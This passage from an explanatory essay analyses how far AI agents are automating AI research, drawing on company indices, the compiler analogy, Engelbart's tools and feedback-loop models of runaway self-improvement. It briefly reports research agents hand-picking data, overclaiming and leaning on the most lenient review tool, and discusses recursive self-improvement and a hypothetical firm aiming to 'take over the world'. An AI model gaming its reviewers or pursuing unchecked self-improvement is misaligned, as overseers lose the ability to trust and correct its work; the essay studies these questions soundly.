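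The agents had received much the same criticism before they finished. They could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer and to outside reviewing tools, and the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It pointed out the hand-picked data and the sweeping conclusions, but listed them beside many small complaints. The agents responded by rerunning experiments, adding checks and caveats, and narrowing their claims, but neither rethought its basic approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools. The AI reviewer saw only bad papers, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted a good one.

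Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, and those who graded the papers were among the study's co-authors. Some of the study's designers disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. These are reasons to be cautious about the exact scores, but the faults that the reviewers named are specific, and the AI reviewer independently found many of them.

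Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. It found a real data set to test on, which was an improvement, but it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no original contribution. A better model might have done better, but they couldn't use Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

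Judging is also becoming a bottleneck inside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that human review of code now holds up its work, and that its staff produce far more ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. It has Claude check every proposed change for bugs. In a test on past changes, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. Code is also easier to review than research, because a bug eventually makes something fail, while a wrong conclusion may not.

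### Measures of the whole job

Both companies have also tried to describe how much of the whole research process AI now does. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The same document reports that, in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the system's successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the definition, since an intern also gets help, and an intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour's work. But the success rate measures what the person and the agent achieve together.

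OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose from January to July, at several levels of difficulty. Another AI system judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out probably favours coding and repairs, where one can tell whether the work succeeded, over research whose results take weeks to interpret.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's chart as showing a flat horizon on real research tasks. A *horizon* is the length of task that an agent can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. Both readings can be true. If success rises from 80% to 90% on one-hour tasks and from 30% to 35% on eight-hour tasks, every group has improved, but the 50% horizon is still shorter than eight hours. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder tasks of the same length, which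 would hide some progress. Neither reading shows how fast research itself is moving.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

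Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A change of level is also weak evidence about time, because a task can move from AL3 to AL4 and still take as long. The share of tasks led by AI can even rise without any change in the old work. If AI led 1 of a team's 100 tasks and the team then added 34 small tasks led by AI, the share would go from 1% to 26%. A rise this steep in six months surely reflects a real change in how people work at Anthropic, but the index cannot be converted into a speedup.

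Outside checks may improve. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company will publish its measures regularly.

### Fast tasks and slower research

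Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. This is again the company's own assessment, and a 50% gain from AI would be consistent with it. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding, because more staff and chips can also speed up progress.

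At first sight, the finding is hard to square with eight times as much code and with staff who feel four times as productive. Here is an invented project in which coding goes eight times faster and running experiments takes a quarter of the human effort, while nothing else changes:

| Part of the project | Days without AI | Speedup | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 30 | 8 | 3.75 |
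| Running and repairing experiments | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Choosing what to try | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Judging and writing up results | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Whole project | 100 | 1.95 | 51.25 |

The researcher is nearly twice as productive. If the extra experiments add ten days of judging, the gain falls to 1.63 times. Research also needs computing power, and with the same number of chips, Greenblatt's rough formula gives research speedups of 1.44 and 1.31 times respectively. Even if AI wrote every line of code in this project, the company would still be well short of doubling its pace.

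The same formula can be used to check the staff survey. To double research speed with no more chips, researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. If the fourfold gain applied to everything they do, research would go 2.1 times as fast, and the doubling should have appeared. The exponents are too uncertain for the difference between 2.1 and 2 to matter much. The most likely reason the doubling didn't appear is that respondents overestimated the gain or were thinking mainly of the parts of their job that had become fast. Todd draws on other evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and reaches a similar view. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly.

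It is hard to tell from benchmark scores how much AI contributes to AI progress. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the latest acceleration in scores to early 2024, when AI wrote almost none of Anthropic's code and Claude Code was still a year from release. Something else must have started the faster trend, and it may still be driving it.

Anthropic's answer to the point about choosing and judging is that most progress is incremental. Ideas like the transformer come years apart, it argues, and in between people scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If choosing a direction is only a few per cent of the work, AI could do nearly all the rest. By Amdahl's law, researchers who kept only 5% of the work could get through up to 20 times as much.

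Anthropic's argument depends on the work of choosing and judging staying small as everything else grows. But Anthropic has more ideas than it pursues, which suggests that this work doesn't stay small, since somebody has to pick among them. Gundlach and colleagues also found that small improvements, the kind agents are good at testing, explain only a modest part of the measured gain in efficiency, which counts against the argument too.

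Computing power sets a limit that better agents can ease but not remove. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and GPU time for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% over the next week. Other experiments quickly offset about 85% of that fall, because researchers already had more waiting than the machines could run.

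## Whether a language model is another compiler

Programmers looking for a precedent for AI coding tools usually choose the compiler. If the comparison is sound, FORTRAN's record suggests that language models will bring research a large saving on coding and a smaller one on the whole job. If it isn't, the specific differences matter, because some make a model less useful than a compiler and others make it more useful.

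### The case for the comparison

Haldar makes the comparison most plainly in *LLMs are compilers*. He says a compiler translates C++ or Java into assembly language, and a language model translates English into C++ or Java. He quotes a 2023 post in which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, called English "the hottest new programming language". Haldar adds that writing assembly was once a skill too, but it stopped mattering when compilers became good and faster processors made up the remaining difference in speed. Martin Fowler (2025), in *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction*, expects language models to change software development about as much as the first high-level languages did. He thinks no later language or framework had that kind of effect.

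Compilers also met resistance. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how supporters of AI coding use this history. When C was spreading forty years ago, some experienced programmers objected that it gave them less control than assembly, much as FORTRAN's first customers had doubted its efficiency. Alperen Keles argues that compilers are useful because programmers give up control. Someone using a high-level language can't decide where each piece of code sits in memory, as an assembly programmer does, and so doesn't have to think about it. *Coding agents as the new compilers* (Dash, 2026) observes that after each earlier step up in abstraction, only a small share of programmers kept working on the layer below.

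Finally, compilers let more people program. Haldar cites a history of COBOL, a business language from around 1960, according to which companies could train ordinary employees to write useful programs in a few months. FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, a language for querying databases, all raised hopes that everyone would program. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) write in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that this never happened, because the real barrier is judgement and accountability, not syntax.

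That claim is fair for software that a company sells and has to answer for, but too strong for research. General Motors did train its engineers and scientists to write their own FORTRAN programs. They didn't become professional programmers, and they didn't need to, because a scientist often wants a program that only she will run.

### Karpathy's continuum

Karpathy made a broader claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He placed code editors, type checking, search engines, compilers and AI on one continuum, with people gradually doing less of the low-level work. He considers engineers' use of Google Search, IDEs, autocomplete and Claude Code part of the same speed-up. He had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in GDP statistics and found that the growth rate stayed the same, so he expects AI to leave it unchanged too.

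Steady growth is weak evidence here because growth might have slowed without each new technology. A steady trend in algorithmic efficiency is weak evidence for the same reason. Karpathy's claim is also about how work passes from people to machines over decades, so it could be true even if a language model works nothing like a compiler.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They proposed in 2025, and explain further in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They divide programming into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that people will answer for. AI mostly reduces the second part. They cite a 2019 review in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time, depending on the study. By Amdahl's law,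 developers would be between 1.1 and 2.6 times faster if coding took no time. On this view, a model resembles a compiler mainly in that both leave people to decide what to build and answer for the result.

### A request with two meanings

Suppose a researcher has tested two models, A and B, on one set of 100 questions and another of 1,000. She asks an assistant to write a program that gives the average accuracy of each model. With c for the number of correct answers in a set and n for the number of questions, the assistant might average the two percentages:

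`sum(c / n for c, n in results) / len(results)`

Or it might divide all the correct answers by all the questions:

`sum(c for c, n in results) / sum(n for c, n in results)`

| Model | Correct out of 100 | Correct out of 1,000 | Average of the two percentages | Share of all questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 500 | 70% | 54% |
| B | 60 | 600 | 60% | 60% |

Both programs run without errors and look right, but A wins under one and B wins under the other. If the researcher had written the Python herself, she would have had to choose a formula, and the computer would have followed it. She asked in English instead, which left that choice to the assistant.

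Trail of Bits considers compilers' guarantees about meaning, which language models lack, a more important difference than how abstract the language is. These guarantees have gaps, because compilers contain bugs and the C standard leaves some operations undefined. For example, two correct compilers may differ in how they handle adding 1 to the largest value that an ordinary signed integer can hold. But programmers can look up the undefined operations in the standard, while nobody could list everything that English leaves unspecified.

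A model may also respond differently to the same request on different days. Fowler writes that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs, but can't store a prompt and expect the same behaviour each time. Storing the program instead of the prompt is an easy fix. Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because a model that always averaged the percentages would be consistent but still wrong for a researcher who wanted the other figure.

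Language models guessed wrong about Karpathy's intentions when he wrote nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a simple version of ChatGPT. He had written his own routine for combining gradients from eight GPUs, and he told Patel that the models kept trying to get him to use PyTorch's standard one. A compiler would have translated his routine as written. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but they still have to guess whether unusual code is deliberate.

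Guessing can also help. If a programmer types a plus instead of a minus, a compiler will translate the wrong formula, while a model may detect the mistake. Edsger Dijkstra (1979) wrote in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that people had wished for machines like that since the early days of computing, but he doubted that giving instructions in ordinary language would save any work. He argued that communicating across an interface adds to the work divided between person and machine, so a poor interface can leave both with more to do. He valued formal notation because it rules out nonsense that is easy to write in English without noticing.

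The example of the two averages supports Dijkstra. To be sure of getting the right one, the researcher has to describe the formula, which is most of the work of writing it in Python. But he also suspected that machines which took instructions in ordinary language would be as hard to use as to build, and this has turned out to be wrong for many everyday programs. People get useful results from vague requests, partly because they can look at the result and ask again, which he doesn't consider in his essay.

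### Who writes the source code

*Let's talk about LLMs* applies Parnas's remark about automatic programming to language models, which would make them one more higher-level language. Kopec objects in *Why the LLM-Programming Language Analogy Falls Short* that a model isn't a new language. When a team moved from C to Java, people still wrote the source code, but in a different language. When a team using Java adopts a language model, the source code is still Java, but the model writes it. English also isn't at a fixed level of abstraction above Java, since a prompt can describe a whole application in one sentence or spell out an algorithm step by step.

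Programmers fix a bug in a compiled program by correcting the source and generating new machine code, which hardly anyone reads. When a model has written the Java, they or the model usually edit the Java itself, so somebody still needs to understand it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite records of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' saved changes. The developers asked for help with understanding existing code more often than for new code, 19% of the time against 13%. They volunteered their records and may not be typical, but people who use compilers don't normally discard half of the machine code or ask what it means.

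Trust in compilers also comes from the number of people who use them. *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) calls production compilers "artifacts of a software community" as well as pieces of code. When thousands of people depend on one compiler, somebody is likely to find and report a given bug. A script that a model writes for one researcher may never have a second user who could find its bugs.

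### Tests and proofs

A possible reply is that people could check a model's code automatically instead of reading it. *LLM as compiler* (2025) proposes having programmers write a specification, a model turn it into code, and other tools confirm that the code meets the specification. The specification would then be the source, and programmers would not need to keep the code, just as they don't keep machine code under version control today. This would also answer Kopec, because people would be writing the source again.

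The proposal works better when the right result is easy to state. A *test* runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with known answers. A *formal proof* can cover every input, but it shows only that the program matches its specification. Sorting a list suits both methods because the specification is short (the output must contain the same items, in sorted order), while a fast sorting program can be long and complicated.

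Tests and proofs work less well for the researcher's average. If she tests the program on two sets of 100 questions each, both formulas give the same answer and both pass. She could distinguish them by using sets of different sizes, but anyone who thinks of that test has already noticed the ambiguity. To prove the program correct, she would have to write down the formula, which is nearly the whole program.

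An existing program that people trust is often the best specification. Nanochat's *tokenizer* splits text into the units a language model reads. When Karpathy rewrote it in Rust, a language he was new to, he let models write some of the code. He told Patel that he felt safer doing this because he fully understood his older Python version and had tests. Researchers are in a similar position when they want a faster GPU kernel or simulation and already have a slow version that works. A new analysis usually has no trusted version to check against, because researchers run it to find an answer nobody knows yet.

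### Work that no compiler attempts

These differences make a model less dependable than a compiler, but a model can do far more kinds of work. Suppose the researcher asks why model A does much worse on the larger set of questions. An agent can read the wrong answers, identify long questions as a possible cause, write a script that groups the questions by length and run it. If length makes no difference, the agent can test another explanation. A compiler would only translate the script. Even a much better compiler could not choose a problem, repair the design of an experiment or run the experiment.

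Agents can attempt all of this, but they still do some parts better than others. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments but gave up on promising ideas too soon.

Patel put a stronger form of this point to Karpathy. Compilers and better languages had made programmers more productive without causing an explosion in progress, but he argued that a true replacement for a human worker would be different because it would be "labor itself", which he thinks the world is short of. Karpathy replied that computers were labour too, and that the economy carried on as before when they took over many information-processing jobs. He expects AI to spread gradually in the same way, doing some things well and failing at others.

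*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply to the interview, objects that a continuous transition "ends up in the same place". A gradual change can indeed be very large, but that doesn't show that current models will get that far. A continuing fall in the share of research that people have to do themselves would be evidence that they will.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people's part in software work will shrink much further. They argue that once a model can make a decision well, every company can delegate it, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. This argument is persuasive about jobs in software companies but weaker about research speed, because a correct result adds to knowledge even if every rival laboratory could have got it with the same tool.

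### Agents that wrote a compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described an experiment in which several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to build a C compiler (Willison, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code for Modular and considered it real progress but not a revolution. Earlier models had mostly written small pieces of code, whereas these agents had kept a consistent structure across a large system. The structure resembled LLVM's, which Lattner had expected because the model had been trained on decades of compiler engineering.

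The first FORTRAN compiler took 18 man-years, but Backus's group also had to design the language and work out how to compile it efficiently. The agents worked on a language with a published standard, and they could check their work against existing compilers and test suites without asking a person. Few research projects have such a complete set of right answers to check against.

In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) describes hearing at a retreat for software developers about a group that had reproduced the behaviour of GNU Cobol, an existing compiler, in three days. The group produced 70,000 lines of Rust, or about 23,000 a day. The FORTRAN team wrote its compiler's 25,000 instructions at a rate of about six per person per working day, roughly 4,000 times fewer.

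That ratio isn't a useful measure of speedup. A line of Rust isn't equivalent to a machine instruction, and Fowler, who couldn't name the group under the event's rules, doesn't say how many people were in it. Most importantly, the group was copying a compiler that other people had already designed and debugged. Fowler stresses the value of good regression tests, which check that new code still does what the old code did.

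According to Willison, Lattner also expects AI to do much of the work of rewriting and translating programs. This could help the many laboratories that rely on old simulation programs few people understand, provided the laboratories have kept examples of correct output.

The compiler that the agents wrote is an ordinary program that runs without a language model. A researcher can likewise have a model write the script for her averages, then check the formula herself once and run the saved script on every later experiment. For work like this, where someone can state the right result and check it, the analogy with compilers mostly holds, and FORTRAN's record is a fair guide to the time saved. It is a poor guide to how long checking will take, because FORTRAN's users didn't have to review the machine code. It also can't show how much research would speed up if agents learned to choose experiments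 well, because people made those choices both before and after FORTRAN.

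## Tools that help to build better tools, from Engelbart to 2026

Programmers have long written compilers in high-level languages, so a better compiler helps them write the next one. Engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips. Both are *feedback loops*, in which a technology's output helps improve the technology. Nearly every technology arguably has one, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, but none has yet set off progress that kept accelerating by itself. Some of the reasons for this may not apply to an AI model that takes part in research.

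### Engelbart's plan

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, proposed using computers to make people better at solving hard problems. He planned for his team to develop tools that would help them develop better tools, then use those to develop still better ones.

In 1968 Engelbart showed his team's work to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists what they saw: the first mouse shown in public, interactive text, email, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked documents that the web later used. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers would be good for, and his team had working versions of these tools.

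Even so, the team never pulled ahead of everyone else. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group broke up. The tools don't seem to have made the group radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

### The UberTool exchange

Hanson told this story in 2008 to test a worry about AI. He had imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to push a set of tools through a rapid burst of mutual improvement until it could "take over the world", and then asked what would make such a plan believable. Engelbart never claimed his team could do anything like this, but Hanson thought it was the closest real case. If a head start on a powerful new technology were enough for such a plan to work, Engelbart's team should have had a chance.

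In *Friendly Teams*, a post on the same blog, Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of tool builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. A mouse, for example, is of little use until other people have made cheap screens and written programs that use it. On this view, better tools help to build better tools across a whole economy, and the gains are spread across it too. Hanson ended by asking why anyone who did not expect runaway growth from UberTool would expect it from a small team of AI minds.

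One reader pointed out that Engelbart's team had expected people to switch from the normal keyboard to a one-handed one, pressing several keys at once like a chord. Hardly anyone did. A small team that relies on its own tools can get used to things that few other people want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote for the same blog, replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough, because the people stayed the same. A better editor helped Engelbart's programmers write and share code but did not make them better at inventing the next editor. In a 2008 post that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Yudkowsky used *recursion* to mean giving an AI the task "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Improvements would then change the AI that was doing the inventing.

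Engelbart's case fits Hanson's explanation because his team was small, and Yudkowsky's because the team members' minds did not change. AI companies now meet part of Yudkowsky's condition, because each new model does more of the work on its successor. But they also depend on the wider community Hanson describes for chips, open-source software and users who find faults.

### A compiler applied to itself

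An optimizing compiler rewrites programs so that they run faster. It is a program too, so its developers can use it to compile its own source code. Suppose its optimizations make a typical program run twice as fast:

1. An old compiler that does not optimize translates the new compiler's source code. The result, copy 1, takes 10 minutes to compile some large program.
2. Copy 1 compiles the same source code. The result, copy 2, takes 5 minutes to compile the large program.
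3. Copy 2 compiles the source code again. Copy 3 also takes 5 minutes.

Copies 2 and 3 contain the same instructions, because copies 1 and 2 apply the same optimizations, though copy 2 applies them faster. Developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, test for this and suspect a bug if copies 2 and 3 differ.

Further gains require someone to think of a new optimization, and a faster compiler helps that person only a little. If she spends 10% of her time waiting for programs to compile, halving the wait makes her 1.05 times faster. At the 4% a year that Proebsting estimated for compiler research, one year's improvement would speed up the next year's work by about 0.4%, raising the annual improvement from 4% to 4.02%.

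The feedback loop is stronger for chips, because chip designers depend on heavy computation. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that better chips run the design tools more efficiently, yet improvement has not become uncontrolled. It argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor, as smartphone sales did when the market filled up around 2015. That is probably right, but the limit can be a long way off. By Brooks's estimate, the price-performance of computers improved about a millionfold in 30 years.

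### When a loop sustains itself

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong a loop in AI research has to be to produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same.

Their basic model has two ways for past progress to affect new progress. One is the direct effect in Jones's model, where earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through AI, since better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. They measure each effect as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if

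direct effect + (effect of AI capability on new improvements × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

For example, suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency directly raises the next year's improvement by 0.5%. Suppose it also raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the next year's improvement by 0.1%. The total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is too low to sustain acceleration. If AI helped three times as much, the total would be 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, and progress would keep speeding up.

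The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached. If the level rises by 1% and the yearly improvement by only 0.7%, the growth rate falls. The table shows this for a hypothetical laboratory whose efficiency starts at 100 and is growing by 50 a year, with no new staff or chips.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate at the start | After efficiency has doubled | After it has quadrupled |
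|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no help from AI) | 50% | 35% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 41% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Dividing AI's part by 1 minus the direct effect also gives the strength of the AI loop as a single number. In the example, this number is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 at first and 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 if AI helps three times as much. For a compiler applied to itself, it is close to zero.

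A loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress while a company keeps adding people and chips. Suppose the added people and chips alone would raise a model's score by 10 points a year, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. The 10 points help researchers gain another 5, which help them gain another 2.5, and so on up to a total of 20. By this arithmetic, a loop at half the critical strength would eventually double the pace of progress. At a strength of 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

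Cunningham and colleagues warn that the elasticities can change. AI may help with only some of the algorithms that training needs. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. This is Amdahl's law again, and the acceleration would be temporary unless AI also began to improve the other process. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. A kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

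An acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop depends only on the abilities that AI research uses. Models might become very good at tasks with checkable answers, such as raising benchmark scores, and so improve their own training, without getting much better at work that is harder to check.

### How strong the loop is now

To apply the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. They rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

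return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

They estimate two of the terms from existing data. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort, meaning people and computing together, have each roughly tripled every year. They set the effect of efficiency on capability at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

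The missing term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain has probably been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the first version of Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no speedup at that time, and then take Anthropic's later staff survey, with its fourfold gain, at face value. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. The following figures are arithmetic from these two rates, not measurements:

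| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | After 5 points | After 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (estimate since coding agents appeared) | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 15% (threshold) | 2.0 times | 8.1 times |

Two of the paper's nine authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in a note for METR. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, for which the paper lists several published estimates. Putting each into the same formula, with research effort still tripling every year, gives these results:

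| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, for the largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues, for all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (Ho in 2026, for all stages of training) | 7% |

Under the last estimate, the 9% would already be above the threshold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold should be higher.

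The 9% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold survey answer is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and they expect each point now helps research more than it did in 2025. They also leave out a slower loop, in which more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips. They conclude that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

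### Whether computing power holds it back

Even a large supply of AI researchers may not help if they all have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They used the elasticity of substitution, which also appears in Kwa's model of coding and other work.

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power is above 1, clever design can make up for a shortage of experiments, and software alone might set off runaway progress. If it is below 1, extra AI labour can speed up research only to a limit. Runaway progress would then require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

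One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and employees is based on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, so if it can easily replace employees, companies should have moved heavily towards it. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use about 380 times as much of it per employee.

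Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments at nearly the scale of the largest models instead of computing power. These experiments need more computing as models grow. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a large experiment needs 1,000 times as much of it, the experiment costs 100 times more. Measured this way, experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, and companies kept paying for them. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

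The two estimates imply very different gains from AI. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 10 while the chips stay the same, and labour and computing start with equal weight. Research effort then rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but does not rise at all if it is zero.

Both estimates use the same 27 yearly observations, so we can't tell from the data alone which is right. The answer depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that sometimes they can't.

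The data on research computing are also very limited. Whitfill and Wu had only one press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate with a very different split for OpenAI in the same year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

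### Losses on each turn of the loop

Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but expects the loop to be "lossy". He argues that runaway improvement requires models to keep improving their successors, by a larger amount each time, without the process losing efficiency. He expects friction to break these conditions and progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert attributes more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant, to gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about the similar promise of AutoML, which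 searched automatically for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model tend to come up with similar solutions, so ten thousand copies are a poor substitute for the community Hanson described, whose members know different things.

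Lambert relies mostly on his own experience, and the AutoML comparison is not very close. AutoML searched among options that people had specified, whereas a language model can write a method that nobody had listed. The shortage of tasks would also ease if models could plan work for other models. Lambert predicts that they will run into the same problem, but he gives no evidence that this will happen at the same point. His argument that researchers have to balance many goals is stronger, and it fits what Kirgis and colleagues found when they gave agents research questions without a score.

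### Why estimates of the gap differ

According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

Naam places a lot of weight on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. The models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the same 80% rate on tasks of about three hours. Naam estimates from ECI scores that GPT-5.6 Sol should reach it on tasks of about four hours, which is 16 times the length found in OpenAI's records.

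As Naam says, the tasks differ, so the 16 doesn't measure how inflated the benchmark results are. It doesn't measure the loop either, because a model that needs one correction in an hour can still save a researcher most of that hour.

The smaller gap comes from two generous assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold survey answer, although they doubt it, and they treat it as a fourfold rise in total research effort. They note that labour is only part of that effort, and Greenblatt's rough formula gives labour a weight of 0.55. The table shows the gap under less generous assumptions, using illustrative inputs that are not Naam's own.

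| Assumed rise in staff productivity over 16 ECI points | Weight of labour | Gain in research effort per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 0.55 | 5% | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 1 | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 2 times | 0.55 | 2% | 6.5 times |

A twofold gain is the top of the range that technical workers reported when METR asked about the value of their work. Using that figure and a realistic weight for labour puts the gap inside Naam's range. The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, and Naam's is closer to what the evidence up to September 2026 supported.

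### Whether full automation would be enough

All of these estimates describe AI that helps people. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all the research. They expect progress to become much faster at that point, and ask whether it would then keep accelerating.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that could design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree that this is certain, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

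Full automation makes the loop much stronger. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then sustains itself if doubling the researchers more than doubles the software's efficiency before the effect of the added researchers wears off. Earlier tools did nothing comparable, because a better compiler does not add programmers to the team that uses it.

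Eth and Davidson weigh this feedback against diminishing returns. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown, and argue that full automation could be enough to overcome them. But this comparison leaves out growth in computing power. If that growth produced part of the past progress, the comparison overstates the researchers' contribution, and AI researchers without additional computing power would make less progress than it suggests.

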